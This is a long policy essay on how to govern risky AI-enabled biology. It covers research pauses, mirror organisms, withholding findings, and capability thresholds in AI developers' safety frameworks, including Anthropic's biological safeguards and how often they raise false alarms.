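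Canada regulates work with pathogens regardless of who funds it. Under its Human Pathogens and Toxins Act, anyone who wants to work with most disease-causing organisms, whether at a university or a private company, generally needs a licence from the Public Health Agency of Canada. Research applicants must also submit a plan for managing biosafety and biosecurity risks. The licensing requirement closes most of the private funding gap, and inspectors can visit laboratories that have never applied for a public grant. But the licence covers activities with physical organisms and toxins, so if the invented team moved to Toronto, the Act would require a licence to test its variants but not to train the model or put it online.

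## When should work be paused or findings withheld before the risk is settled?

Unlike turning down a grant, which stops one project, a pause stops every project of a particular kind, including the harmless ones, usually because nobody can yet tell which are dangerous. Withholding a finding happens after the experiment has worked, when someone has to decide who may read about it. Biologists and governments have tried both, with mixed results.

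### Three pauses

| Pause | Who called it | What it covered | Planned length | Actual length |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recombinant DNA, 1974 | Leading researchers in the field | Two types of experiment | Until an international meeting | 7 months |
| Bird flu, 2012 | 39 flu researchers | Making H5N1 bird flu spread more easily between mammals | 60 days | 1 year |
| US funding, 2014 | US government | New federal money for making flu, SARS and MERS viruses more dangerous | Under a year | 3 years and 2 months |

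By 1974 biologists could copy recombinant DNA, which combines DNA from different organisms, inside bacteria, and some of them worried about what the bacteria might do outside the laboratory. The biochemist Paul Berg gathered a small group, including James Watson, to write an open letter, which *Science* published that July. According to *Asilomar, Gene Cloning's Origins, and Its Commercial Fate*, the group asked scientists to hold off on experiments with certain resistance genes and with genes from animal viruses, but asked only that they not undertake related work with animal DNA lightly. In DNA Learning Center's *The moratorium letter regarding risky experiments, Paul Berg*, Berg objects to the word "moratorium" because the group had never thought every experiment was dangerous.

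Many scientists protested the recombinant DNA ban, but all complied, according to the National Library of Medicine's *Recombinant DNA Technologies and Researchers' Responsibilities, 1973-1980*. In February 1975, about 150 scientists met with lawyers and other guests at Asilomar, a conference centre in California. Working groups had made a preliminary assessment of the hazards, but nobody had shown the experiments were safe. The meeting still narrowed the ban, as *Trust in Science* describes, and the work resumed under strict guidelines.

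Afterwards, the organisers faced legislators who wanted to control the research and some activists who wanted to ban it. The history magazine Distillations reports that by 1977 Berg was calling the exercise "nightmarish and disastrous", and that Watson dismissed the moratorium as "a silly emotional response". Scientists who announce a possible danger to the public can't then expect to make the decision alone, and there seems little reason why they should.

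The bird flu pause began after two teams modified H5N1 viruses to spread through the air between ferrets, which stand in for people in flu research. Ron Fouchier led one team in Rotterdam, and Yoshihiro Kawaoka led the other at the University of Wisconsin–Madison. In January 2012, they and other flu researchers paused such experiments, including work with the viruses they had already made (University of Wisconsin–Madison, *Flu researchers pause for thought*, 2012). CIDRAP's *Researchers announce pause in controversial H5N1 studies* reports that the chair of the US government's biosecurity advisory board had promoted a pause, with the recombinant DNA moratorium as a partial model.

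According to *Transmission studies resume for avian flu* (Fouchier, García-Sastre and colleagues, 2013), the researchers wanted time to explain the benefits of the work, describe their precautions and let governments review their rules. They did not plan to measure the risk.

The US government called its own pause in October 2014, after accidents at federal laboratories, none of which involved gain-of-function experiments. It withheld new money from projects that scientists could reasonably expect to make influenza, SARS or MERS viruses more harmful, or more transmissible through the air, in mammals (U.S. Government, 2014). Agency heads could make exceptions for urgent work. Newser's *The Moratorium Was 'Unprecedented.' Now It's Over* reports that the pause affected 21 projects already under way, and that 10 of them later received exceptions.

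Officials used this interval better than the flu researchers had used theirs. The National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity (NSABB) drew on a risk-benefit assessment of about 1,000 pages, an ethical analysis and two public workshops at the National Academies. NSABB's *Meeting Summary* (2016) reports the board's conclusion that only a small subset of gain-of-function research needed extra oversight, but that existing rules missed part of that subset. The board also concluded that some studies should not go ahead at all because their benefits could not justify the risks. It declined to list forbidden experiments and instead proposed eight principles for judging each project, including that no safer method could answer the same question equally well.

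The government's December 2017 framework also used eight criteria, and NIH's *Notice Announcing the Removal of the Funding Pause for Gain-of-Function Research Projects* (2017) ended the pause. According to Scientific American's *U.S. Lifts Moratorium on Funding Controversial, High-Risk Virus Research*, NIH director Francis Collins said the new policy was not a significant shift, since the agency had kept assessing and funding some gain-of-function experiments throughout.

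### What a pause needs

A pause needs an end condition that somebody has both the power and a reason to meet. In February 2012 the World Health Organization (WHO) recommended extending the bird flu pause until "the relevant authorities" had clarified the safety conditions for the research, but set no date. By October, Dutch advisers had accepted the containment that the Rotterdam laboratory already used, an enhanced version of the second-highest level, while Canada required the highest. Fouchier, García-Sastre and Kawaoka argued in *The Pause on Avian H5N1 Influenza Virus Transmission Research Should Be Ended* that it was unreasonable to wait until every country had decided. Their objection was reasonable, because waiting for every country lets the slowest government determine how long the pause lasts. In January 2013 the researchers ended the pause themselves with a letter from 40 scientists,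 as CIDRAP's *Research moratorium on modified H5N1 viruses ends* (2013) reports.

The funding pause had a clearer condition for ending, the adoption of a new policy. Officials expected this to take about nine months, but missing that target had no consequence. The projects that NIH suspended in 2025 have the same problem. A pause can also end too early. In CIDRAP's *Feds lift gain-of-function research pause, offer guidance*, Thomas Inglesby says he would have liked to see the 2017 framework working before the pause ended. A fixed date for reviewing the new rules would have met much of his concern without keeping laboratories idle for longer.

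Somebody also has to enforce the pause and explain what it covers. The recombinant DNA researchers relied on one another's restraint, while the US government used its control over funding, which is effective with researchers who need grants. But flu researcher Stacey Schultz-Cherry told the advisory board that her order from NIH also stopped projects tracking flu viruses already in circulation, according to KBIA (2014), even though the announcement had exempted most work on natural viruses. Ryan Ritterson of Gryphon Scientific, the company that carried out the risk-benefit assessment, told NSABB in 2016 that many researchers had stopped because they were unsure whether the moratorium applied to them. He suggested giving them someone to ask, which would take very little effort compared with the months of work lost to unnecessary pauses.

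A pause also needs a research plan, because waiting has option value only if people learn something in the meantime, and a pause can block the experiments that would teach them most. Fouchier and colleagues argued that they could not fully assess the danger of H5N1 without more of the work they had stopped. The epidemiologist Marc Lipsitch told CIDRAP that only dangerous experiments could show whether a particular natural strain might easily become transmissible, but that the answer was not very useful because every strain is different. The two sides disagreed more about the value of the missing knowledge than about how to get it. A pause on releasing an AI model is easier to justify in this respect, because the developer can keep testing the model during the pause.

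Pausing work in one country may also move it elsewhere. When the bird flu pause ended, scientists could restart in the European Union, Canada and China, but the United States had not finished its rules. MDedge, a medical news service, reports that Fouchier was the only researcher studying airborne transmission of H5N1 in mammals who could announce that he would soon resume. "If this had been the Netherlands, would the U.S. wait?" he asked, according to Science News' *H5N1 influenza research moratorium ends*. The American delay therefore affected who did the next experiments but did not prevent them. They went to a laboratory whose precautions Dutch experts had reviewed. Computational work can move much more easily, including to places without any such review.

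Before pausing a type of AI-enabled science, a government should be able to name the result it is waiting for, who will produce it, and when the pause will end if that result doesn't arrive. If it can't, it would usually do better to review projects one at a time.

### Should anyone build a mirror organism?

The three pauses concerned experiments that scientists could already do. With mirror organisms, the question is whether to stop while nobody can.

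Many of life's molecules could exist in two forms that are mirror images, like a left and a right hand. Living things use only right-handed DNA and left-handed proteins. Chemists can make the opposite versions of some molecules, and a mirror organism would consist entirely of such reversed molecules. *'Mirror life is a very, very bad idea'* (Ireland, 2026) reports scientists' warnings that antibodies and antibiotics might not work against mirror bacteria, and that the viruses and microbes that prey on ordinary bacteria might not detect them. The bacteria could then spread through people, crops and wildlife with little to stop them.

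Scientists raised this possibility as early as 1992, but the warning that changed the debate came in December 2024. In *Science*, 38 scientists, some of whom had worked towards mirror cells, called on colleagues not to create mirror organisms unless compelling evidence emerged that they would not be extraordinarily dangerous. They also asked funders not to support attempts. No research group is now known to be trying to create one, although the European Union, the United States and China have all funded projects with that aim, some as recently as 2019.

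RAND's *A U.S. Strategy to Prevent the Creation of Mirror Life* (2026) argues that the usual approach, watching a technology develop and then managing its harms, would fail for mirror life because once one viable mirror organism existed, the knowledge needed to reproduce and modify it could spread quickly. RAND therefore wants every country and group capable of making one to choose not to. This goal is demanding because a single optimistic group could defeat it, a problem known as the unilateralist's curse.

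There is probably time to try. *A Policymaker's Guide to Mirror Life* (Glickstein and four RAND colleagues, 2026) estimates that scientists might be able to develop mirror life in the next 10 to 30 years. Forecasts like this can quickly become outdated, particularly if AI speeds up the design of the missing parts.

Some experts think the alarm about mirror life is premature. One who spoke to Cara (2026) for *How Seriously Should We Take The Threat of Mirror Life?* does not take the threat seriously at all because nobody has come close to making a mirror organism. Richard Robinson, a materials scientist at Cornell University, thinks science is nowhere near making a mirror bacterium, which would need a complete set of reversed enzymes, membranes and genetic material that all worked together. He also points out that nobody knows whether such a cell could survive or compete outside a controlled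 laboratory. Other scientists argue that well-managed research could lead to better medicines.

Robinson is right that the worst case is speculative. But because the finished organism is as far off as he describes, banning it would require almost nobody to give up a working project. Some evidence also supports the concern. Mirror proteins seem to last longer in the body and provoke weaker immune responses, which makes them attractive as drugs and is also part of the reason to fear a cell made of them. Researchers could test more of the argument with isolated molecules, which can't reproduce.

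The harder dispute is over which preparatory work to stop. Ireland reports that the Mirror Biology Dialogues Fund, an international group of experts, warned in late 2025 that other research could inadvertently make mirror life possible. The group is worried about the combination of two fields, one that makes mirror molecules and one that is trying to build an ordinary cell from scratch. In March 2026 the United Nations' scientific advisory board noted that laboratories had already made mirror enzymes that can copy mirror genetic material.

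Stopping all mirror-molecule research would sacrifice promising drugs and much basic biology. Waiting until somebody is about to assemble a mirror cell might leave too little time to act. The hardest case is an intermediate step, making a mirror ribosome. Ribosomes build a cell's proteins, so a mirror version could make mirror drugs much more cheaply, but it would also remove one of the largest obstacles to a mirror cell. A sensible compromise would be to allow work on small mirror molecules but require international review before anyone builds a working mirror ribosome. That would delay a few laboratories, and some chemists would reasonably object that they do not intend to make a cell.

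The US policy of July 2026 leaves this dispute unsettled. It bars federal money for creating dangerous mirror organisms, but a project on a single mirror enzyme would probably not need special review while a mirror cell remains a decade or more away.

### How the advisory board changed its mind

Once a result exists, the choice is how much of it to publish. In December 2011, NSABB recommended that the two bird flu papers be published without the details that someone could misuse, and that only vetted experts receive the full versions. This required a system for sharing the details safely, which did not exist. CIDRAP's *NSABB wants clarifications in Fouchier's H5N1 manuscript* (2012) reports that experts convened by the WHO concluded the following February that nobody could create one quickly. American and Dutch export rules on sensitive information were one obstacle.

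The board met again on 29 and 30 March 2012 to consider revised manuscripts and new data. According to Scientific American's *Bias Accusation Rattles U.S. Biosecurity Board that OK'd Mutant Flu Publications*, officials had essentially ruled out limited access, so members had to choose between full publication and none. Members with different estimates of the danger might otherwise have agreed on limited access, as in the earlier invented example of managed access.

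All 18 voting members supported publishing Kawaoka's paper in full. They voted 12 to 6 to publish the data, methods and conclusions of Fouchier's paper, after some scientific clarifications and without certain additional information that could make the work easier to misuse.

NSABB's *Findings and Recommendations* (2012) gives both sides' reasons. The majority thought the viruses in the manuscripts did not appear to be both highly dangerous and able to spread through the air, so the papers would not help anyone misuse the work in the near term. They also thought the data might improve monitoring of natural outbreaks, and feared that secrecy would damage cooperation with countries where H5N1 was circulating. The minority thought that, in Fouchier's data, the modified viruses appeared to spread through the air and to be as harmful as the original strain. They doubted that monitoring programmes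 could make much use of the findings soon.

So the members mainly disagreed about facts, even though they had read the same manuscript and heard the same presentations. They agreed that the government urgently needed a way to give selected people controlled access to sensitive results.

One of the six dissenters, Michael Osterholm, complained in a leaked letter that officials had designed the meeting to produce its outcome. CIDRAP's *NSABB member says officials stacked deck for board's H5N1 decision* (2012) describes the letter, though Osterholm directs the centre that publishes CIDRAP. He objected that the experts who advised on how easily others could repeat the work were doing similar research and would be affected by the decision. He also said that Fouchier had already found another way to achieve transmission, so the same argument would return with the next paper.

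Amy Patterson of NIH rejected the charge in a long reply, summarised in CIDRAP's *NIH rejects charge it slanted the H5N1 agenda for NSABB* (2012). She said her office had sent members a draft agenda eight days before the meeting and found no comments from Osterholm, and that officials from the WHO and the US Department of Agriculture had represented the people who monitor H5N1. She added that the board members were experts, chosen for their impartiality. She answers the complaint about the agenda well but is less convincing on conflicts of interest. The specialists who best understand a hazard often make their living by studying it, and a board can reduce that problem only by also hearing from people who do not.

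Collins cleared both papers for full publication in April (Medical Xpress, 2012), and *Nature* published Kawaoka's within weeks. Twelve votes out of 18 is a clear majority, but a four-fifths rule would have required 15. There was a good case for the higher bar, because publication was irreversible and its consequences could have been catastrophic. There was also a case against it, since a paper on a natural threat might have saved lives and the alternative was complete suppression. No misuse of either paper has come to light since, but that is weak evidence about the danger because misuse was always likely to be rare. The board's best decision may have been to publish the minority's reasons alongside its own, so outsiders can judge the disagreement for themselves.

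### Questions to ask before publishing

Boards like NSABB see very few manuscripts, and usually see them late. *Living Framework and Guidelines for Information Disclosure in Biosecurity* (Atanda, Nicotra, Sperisen and colleagues, 2025) describes a procedure that RAND's biosecurity centre developed for its own research and that other institutions can adapt. The procedure has 26 questions on two forms. Because it starts from information instead of organisms, it can cover the computational work that US funding policy mostly leaves out.

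The invented university team from the previous section, which trains a model to predict virus variants that antibodies fail to recognise, would submit the first form with its proposal. The form takes under half an hour to complete. Its first question is whether the project could discover a new kind of information hazard, create a new example of a known kind or make an existing one worse. A team that can honestly answer "no" is nearly finished, but this team would have to answer "maybe".

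It would then describe the worrying information, a ranked list of variants, and say what harm the list could do, who could exploit it and how severe the harm might be. Next, the team would explain how it will reduce the risk and how it plans to share its results. It might propose to keep the list on a secure computer and publish only the model's average accuracy. The last part of the form covers benefits, both against that harm and elsewhere. Vaccine makers would want exactly the list that the team proposes to hide, so the answers would show early on that complete secrecy defeats the purpose of the project.

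If the project goes ahead, the team completes the second form within eight weeks, and no later than the halfway point. The form takes about an hour.

| Questions | What the team has to answer |
|---|---|
| 1 to 6 | What the hazard is, in more detail, including how new and accessible the information is and who might use it |
| 7 to 10 | How likely the risks are, each on a scale from 1 to 5 |
| 11 to 16 | Whether export controls apply, and how well anyone could limit the harm, prevent misuse, notice it early and trace it to those responsible |

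Researchers may answer "I don't know" to the questions about managing the consequences, since a virologist is unlikely to know how investigators would trace an attack. The organisation's leaders check those answers more closely. The team fills in both forms again at the end of the project, before publication, in case the work has produced something unexpected.

Averages of the scores for likelihood and consequences, after an adjustment, place the project in one of four groups.

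| Risk group | Usual decision |
|---|---|
| Low | Carry on without restrictions |
| Intermediate | Carry on, but publish without hazardous details such as methods or sensitive data |
| High | Carry on, but share the results only with selected people who need them |
| Critical | Do not do the research |

A project that scores 3 for likelihood and 2 for consequences, for example, falls into the intermediate group. Leaders also weigh the written answers and the benefits, and can ask an independent panel to review hard cases.

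The scores are less trustworthy than the questions. Atanda and colleagues warn that the scale can put probabilities of 0.01 per cent and 1 per cent in the same band. For an event that would kill a million people, those probabilities mean 100 and 10,000 expected deaths. They recommend extra care with unlikely but very severe events, the kind that worry biosecurity specialists most. Averaging can also hide a high score, since likelihood scores of 5, 1, 1 and 1 average only 2 before any adjustment.

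The procedure is also a form of self-regulation. The organisation's leaders decide whether to call the panel and whether to follow its advice, and they may want the publicity that a striking paper brings. But an hour and a half of paperwork is worthwhile if it reveals a problem before the work begins, and the written answers would give a later reviewer much more information than the verdict alone.

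Sharing results only with selected people requires someone to run and maintain a system for deciding who gets access. This difficulty defeated the first plan for the bird flu papers. One expert whom RAND consulted also warned that once the government has information, it is very hard to control it further, even on a need-to-know basis.

### A finding that its discoverers held back

Microsoft scientists and their partners built such a system for a study of AI-designed proteins. They found that freely available AI tools could redesign harmful proteins so that the software used to screen DNA orders did not always catch them. Bruce Wittmann, Eric Horvitz and colleagues published the work in *Science* in October 2025 as *Strengthening nucleic acid biosecurity screening against generative protein design tools*.

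The team began work in October 2023 and borrowed its approach to disclosure from computer security, where someone who finds a flaw normally tells the people who can fix it before telling the public. It worked confidentially with DNA suppliers and the makers of screening software, and alerted government officials and biosecurity organisations. The software makers then improved their products, though not perfectly. A preprint gave a general account in December 2024, about 14 months after the work began, and the journal article followed ten months later.

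Even then, the team did not put all its data and code online. The International Biosecurity and Biosafety Initiative for Science (IBBIS), a nonprofit based in Geneva, controls access to them. Applicants have to say who they are, where they work and why they want the material, and experts review each request. The material is divided into tiers by hazard, so a researcher can receive a less sensitive part rather than everything. Successful applicants sign an agreement on how they will use it. IBBIS can release material more widely once it no longer poses a significant risk. Microsoft provided money to keep the service running. *Science* accepted this arrangement in place of the usual public data.

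This is close to what NSABB asked for in 2012, and the delay did some good because the people told first could act on the information. That is true of few biological findings. A software company can update a program within months, but no one can issue a similar fix for the human immune system. The equivalent for a finding about a virus would be to tell vaccine makers and health agencies first, which might take years to produce a benefit.

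Tiered access also slows independent checking and lets a small organisation decide whose research is legitimate. It can't stop someone from repeating the study with the same public tools, but it denies them a finished dataset and a tested method while letting other scientists verify the results. For a finding that defenders need and attackers could use, tiered access is better than full publication or complete suppression, the two options the advisory board had to choose between in 2012.

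## Can thresholds agreed in advance replace agreement on the risk?

Suppose a biologist believes it will be twenty years before any AI tool can help someone design a dangerous virus, while a security official expects one within two. They can still agree that if a tool ever passes a stated test, its developer will offer it only to vetted users. The biologist gives up little by agreeing, since to them the restriction seems unlikely to apply for decades, and the official gets protection at about the time they expect the danger.

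A promise like this is an if-then commitment, a rule fixed in advance that requires a named safeguard if a tool reaches a stated level of ability, called a capability threshold. A sceptic may accept the promise but not an immediate restriction, as some invented numbers show. Suppose vetting places a burden of 10 units a year on science, or 50 over five years if it starts today. A biologist who sees a 5 per cent chance that any tool will reach the threshold in that time expects the promise to impose a burden of at most 2.5 units.

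Setting the rule before a model is finished also helps, because a developer that has just spent heavily on a model has strong reasons to interpret a worrying result favorably.

But a promise to act at an agreed threshold only settles disputes about when a danger will arrive. It doesn't help two people who both expect the tool next year but disagree about whether vetting is worth the delay to medicine. People also have to agree on how to test whether the threshold has been crossed, and that has caused most of the trouble with thresholds so far.

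### What a commitment has to contain

A usable commitment has six parts. The example in the table is invented.

| Part | What it settles | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Capability | The ability that people fear | Helping people with basic training do the laboratory work involved in making a virus |
| Indicator | Something measurable that stands in for it | How often trainees finish a harmless practice project |
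| Test | Who measures it, how and when | An outside laboratory runs a randomised trial before each major release |
| Trigger | The result that counts | Trainees are at least twice as likely to finish with the model as with the internet alone |
| Response | What happens next | Only vetted users get detailed help with virology |
| Person responsible | Who must act | The developer's head of safety |

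In full, the commitment would read: "If an outside laboratory finds that trainees are at least twice as likely to finish the practice project with our model as with the internet alone, our head of safety will publish the result and, within 14 days, limit detailed virology help to vetted users."

Whether a trial result triggers this commitment depends on how the commitment treats statistical uncertainty. The Boston trial of mid-2025 chatbots estimated an improvement of about 1.4 times, with a plausible range reaching 2.62. Because the best estimate is below 2, the commitment does not require action. The same data would have required action if the commitment applied whenever a trial could not rule out a doubling.

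The commitment therefore needs a rule for inconclusive results. For example, the developer could apply the limits for six months as an interim measure while the laboratory runs a larger trial. The commitment should also state what would end the restriction, because otherwise the sceptic would have agreed to a permanent one.

### Proposals for biological tools

In 2025 the National Academies recommended that the US Defense Department and the US AI Safety Institute (now the Center for AI Standards and Innovation) develop an if-then strategy for AI-enabled biological tools. *The "If-Then" Approach to AI Biosecurity* (2025), a post from the University of Virginia, reproduces the recommendation. It describes a chain in which officials monitor for a certain capability once a certain dataset appears, then watch for a certain output once the capability appears. The chain starts with data because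 a capable model needs a large, high-quality dataset to learn from, so the appearance of one should give early warning.

One of the committee's examples is data that link viral genomes to how viruses spread in populations. If such data become available, officials should check whether anyone is building models of transmissibility that could help design new threats. Another example is a model that could "predictably generate a novel replication-competent virus", meaning a new virus able to multiply. If such a model appears, officials should assess the risk of bioweapon development.

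The responses are to monitor, watch and assess, none of which restricts anything. That made the proposal easy to accept, but an official who completed every assessment would still have to decide what to do.

The wording also proved hard to apply within the year. In the phage project, about 6 per cent of the genomes the team made yielded working viruses, all similar to known ones. It is unclear whether that result meets the terms "predictably" and "novel". A numerical trigger for any kind of virus would have been more useful than "predictably". For example, the result would have met a trigger of one working design in twenty, but not a trigger of one in two.

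Luhachack, Connell and Berger (2026), two of whom work at the National Academies, include a table in *From capability uplift to capability governance* that pairs each development with questions to ask and measures to take. Four of its seven rows are summarised here.

| If this appears | Then find out | Then consider |
|---|---|---|
| AI agents that turn a broad biological goal into a plan for computer and laboratory work | Whether they only suggest ideas or can also order materials and run instruments | Human approval before any outside action, records that nobody can alter unnoticed |
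| Models that predict microbes' traits from their genes across many species | Whether the predictions extend to traits such as virulence or resistance | Testing in a closed environment, a review of benefits and risks before wide release |
| Automated laboratories that shorten the cycle of building and testing | Which experiments they automate, and on which organisms | Approved lists of procedures, stock controls, independent audits |
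| AI systems that greatly shorten the time from detecting a pathogen to a candidate treatment | Whether the gain is reproducible and safe to use in an emergency | Emergency partnerships cleared in advance, secure computing |

The last row is unusual because good news triggers it. Most frameworks commit people to restricting a dangerous tool but not to speeding up a useful one, and a sceptic might be more willing to sign a document that did both.

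Luhachack and colleagues present the rows as illustrations, without validated thresholds. They want anyone who uses them to consider severity, confidence, reversibility, benefits and who is responsible. They also acknowledge that somebody has to pay for constant testing, up-to-date benchmarks and people able to audit the models, and that the burden may fall unevenly. A university group with two programmers and a good protein model probably can't afford what a large company can, so a public testing service would have to be in place before any duty to test.

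Specialists like the idea of agreeing on thresholds in advance. *Biosecurity Governance Across Uncertain Artificial Intelligence Futures* (Attal-Juncqua, Mahoney and colleagues, 2025) describes a workshop that RAND and the Nuclear Threat Initiative held in Paris in February 2025. The participants wanted to move from broad scenarios to measurable indicators, and thought that if-then thresholds would allow timely action even where nobody could fully quantify the risk. RAND reports strong support for modular frameworks that tie concrete triggers to responses chosen in advance. The workshop had only about 25 participants, though, and settling on a particular trigger is much harder than agreeing that triggers should be concrete.

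RAND's own framework followed in December 2026. In *Risk Thresholds and Policy Responses for AI-Enabled Biological Tools*, Berke, Haydon and colleagues (2026) argue that no existing mechanism ties safeguards to specific advances in these tools, and that current rules cannot respond to a new hazardous capability in near real time. Their framework sets risk thresholds for hazardous capabilities, matches those capabilities to policy responses, and includes actions for policymakers to take beforehand.

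The early actions may matter most, because a promise to give only vetted scientists access to a tool cannot be kept until someone has built a way to vet them. NSABB's plan of December 2011 to share the bird flu details only with vetted experts failed because no such system existed. A government that adopted RAND's approach could fund the vetting system now, at modest cost, and leave it idle until a tool crossed the threshold.

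Someone must also monitor AI biological tools, because they come from hundreds of laboratories that have made no commitments. RAND previously worked with the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British think tank, on an index that evaluated advanced biological tools. RAND's *Risk Index Observatory (RIO) for AI Biological Tools* describes a project that builds on that index and could regularly provide the indicators needed to tell when a threshold has been crossed.

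### How AI developers use thresholds

Developers of general-purpose models have gone further than governments. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), most of them publish safety frameworks, under which they commonly test a model's capabilities, add safeguards, and then analyse the remaining risk. METR compared twelve of these frameworks in 2025 and found capability thresholds in nine, conditions for halting deployment in nine and conditions for halting development in eight.

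OpenAI and Anthropic each have a lower and an upper threshold for biological and chemical weapons. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) quotes OpenAI's thresholds, and Anthropic gives its own in the *System Card* (2026) for its September models.

| Developer | Lower threshold | Upper threshold |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | "High": meaningful help for people with basic technical training in creating a known threat | "Critical": enabling an expert to develop a highly dangerous new threat, or completing the whole engineering process without human intervention |
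| Anthropic | "CB-1": meaningful help for someone with a basic technical background in making a known weapon | "CB-2": replacing the rare expert talent that limits the development of new weapons |

The lower thresholds are similar but differ in detail. OpenAI measures a model's help against the tools people had in 2021. If a developer instead compared its model with whatever rivals already offered, it could always argue that the model added very little. Five successive releases that each raised an attacker's chances by 15 per cent would double them, yet no single release would appear responsible for the increase. A fixed baseline prevents this, but eventually every new model will exceed the threshold, which will then no longer distinguish between them.

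In *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds*, Anterola, Ball and colleagues (2026) complain that companies chose their thresholds ad hoc and often rely on private tests, so outsiders can't check whether a model has crossed one. They also find that OpenAI's threshold for cyberattacks depends on what a model can do, while Google DeepMind's depends on whether the model adds expected harm "at severe scale", so a model could cross one without crossing the other.

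One proposal is a common minimum based on expected harm. For each kind of attack, the yearly expected harm is N × P × h, where N is the number of attempts, P the chance that an attempt succeeds and h the harm if it does. The harm due to AI is the expected harm with the model minus the expected harm without it. A multiplier then adjusts for the kind of release, with ordinary public access set at 1.

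Suppose there are two attempts a year, a success would kill 10,000 people, and a model raises the chance of success from 0.1 to 0.2 per cent. Expected deaths rise from 20 to 40 a year, so the model adds 20. With a multiplier of 0.1 for vetted access and 3 for open release, it would add 2 deaths a year under vetted access and 60 under open release. Under a limit of 50, the developer could offer the model to the public but could not let people download it.

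These numbers are invented, and in biology it is hard to replace them with real estimates. Anterola and colleagues produce an illustrative calculation for cyberattacks, where they can draw on recorded losses and realistic tests, but conclude that there is too little biological evidence to support any shared figure. A threshold based on expected harm requires the probabilities that experts dispute. Thresholds based on abilities avoid that dispute but leave open how much harm an ability would cause.

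### Claude Opus 4 and after

The best-documented threshold decision is one Anthropic made in May 2025. Its policy required stricter protections against misuse and theft, called AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3), once a model could help people with modest resources and expertise make chemical or biological weapons. Claude Sonnet 3.7, released earlier that year, had not needed them. Claude Opus 4 did clearly better on the important tests, and Anthropic "could not rule out the need" for the protections, although it had not determined that they were required.

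So Anthropic applied the protections, which it had begun preparing before it had a model that might need them. The policy allowed the company to use a higher standard than it was sure it needed, and to relax the protections if it later concluded that the model was below the threshold. The protections were the default, and removing them required evidence. This is a sensible way to handle doubt when the response is manageable and reversible.

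War on the Rocks (2026) reports that several developers crossed their own biological thresholds between December 2024 and May 2025.

Anthropic had hoped that crossing a threshold would change its own behaviour and also give it evidence it could take to governments and competitors to convince them that the danger was real. In a February review, Anthropic (2026) reported that the thresholds had pushed its staff to build better safeguards, and that OpenAI and Google DeepMind had adopted broadly similar frameworks. But consensus about the risks had mostly not appeared.

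Biology was the main example of what the company called a "zone of ambiguity". Its models passed most of the quick tests, so it could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, but the tests were not enough to show that the risk was high. The company had supported a long laboratory trial, but the results were ambiguous, and more powerful models were available before the trial ended. A company that is unsure about the risk has a weak case for asking its rivals to act.

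The same revision removed a promise to stop developing models if they outpaced the company's safety measures. Shapero (2026), in *Anthropic narrows AI safety policy pledge*, quotes the explanation that pausing one developer while others carried on without strong protections "could result in a world that is less safe". Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, objects that many people had relied on the old promises when making important decisions.

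Anthropic's reasoning about competition is plausible, but competitors could have declined to pause in 2023 too. A developer that will keep a promise only if others do the same should put that condition in the promise, so that nobody relies on the part that may be dropped. GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* notes, however, that the company still commits to maintaining at least ASL-3 protections at its chemical and biological thresholds, whatever its competitors do.

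In September 2026 Anthropic judged, "with some uncertainty", that its newest model had crossed CB-1 but not CB-2. It released the model in two forms. Claude Fable 5.1, for general use, kept the previous version's biological safeguards, while Claude Mythos 5.1, for vetted users, had looser ones. In November Anthropic reached the same conclusion about CB-2 for version 5.2.

Part of the evidence for the November decision came from an exercise with expert teams, which Mowshowitz quotes in *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (2026). Some teams had up to 16 hours to work on bacteriophages. Graders estimated that producing the same reports without the model would have taken 15 working days, up from 8.4 for Claude Opus 5.5. Thirteen of the 16 phage participants thought they could not have finished in time without the model. Yet no report scored above 3 out of 10 for feasibility, and the model often exaggerated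 how new an idea was.

Mowshowitz agrees that the model had not crossed CB-2 but asks what higher number would have changed the answer. The question is fair because CB-2 has a capability, indicators, a test and a decision-maker but no stated trigger, so an outsider cannot predict the decision from the results.

### When one missing step is enough

Developers cannot ethically test whether a model would take someone all the way to a working weapon, so they test individual steps. If the threshold describes the finished weapon, a developer needs evidence about every step to conclude that a model has crossed it, but only one weak result to conclude that it has not. In the November exercise, the low feasibility scores could serve as that weak result. Even developers acting in good faith are therefore biased toward finding that a model has not crossed the threshold, and the bias grows with the number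 of steps.

Suppose there are five steps, and a hazardous model has an 80 per cent chance of passing the test for each one. Its chance of passing all five is 0.8 to the fifth power, or 33 per cent. An evaluator who requires a model to pass all five tests before classing it as hazardous would miss about two in three hazardous models.

One remedy is to add warning levels below the threshold. Each level would have its own response and would depend on something the developer can measure, such as how much time a model saves an expert or how often people have to correct it. A partial result would then count in favour of acting, and the developer would have to justify doing nothing. On the November figures, Mythos 5.2 would have triggered a warning level set at ten working days saved, but Opus 5.5 would not. Anyone who sets that level now has already seen these results, so it could fairly apply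 only to later models.

A more sensitive alarm also gives more false alarms. The table compares three rules for the invented five-step test. As before, a hazardous model passes each step 80 per cent of the time, while a harmless one does so 30 per cent of the time.

| Act if the model passes | Hazardous models missed | False alarms among harmless models |
|---|---|---|
| All five steps | 67% | 0.2% |
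| At least four | 26% | 3% |
| At least three | 6% | 16% |

If five models in every hundred are hazardous, acting on three steps catches almost all of them but also restricts about 15 harmless ones, so roughly three in four restricted models are harmless. Waiting for all five steps would catch about three fewer hazardous models and restrict about 15 fewer harmless ones. Acting on three steps is therefore better if missing a hazardous model is more than five times as bad as restricting a harmless one.

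Most people would accept that ratio if the response were a two-week outside review, but far fewer would if it shut cancer researchers out of a leading model for a year. Early warnings should therefore trigger less disruptive responses, such as a larger trial or an outside opinion, and only stronger evidence should trigger restrictions. The calculation also assumes that errors in the five tests are independent. If a model does badly in all of them because the testers used it clumsily, a lower bar will help much less than the table indicates.

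Anthropic's safeguards for Claude Fable 5 give some idea of how false alarms affect users. In June 2026, the company's *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026) explained that the safeguards were set conservatively and would sometimes catch harmless requests. They affected fewer than 5 per cent of sessions on average, and users in those sessions got an answer from a weaker model instead. Two months later, Constantin (2026), in *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards*, reported that the company had cut the biology blocks by about 85 per cent to reduce false alarms, while still barring dual-use work such as virology and toxicology.

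Anthropic evidently decided that most of the original blocks were not worth keeping. For two months, some biologists had worked with a weaker model than they needed. That loss was small and, unlike an open release, reversible. But virologists remain shut out of the general version, and they include many of the people who develop vaccines.

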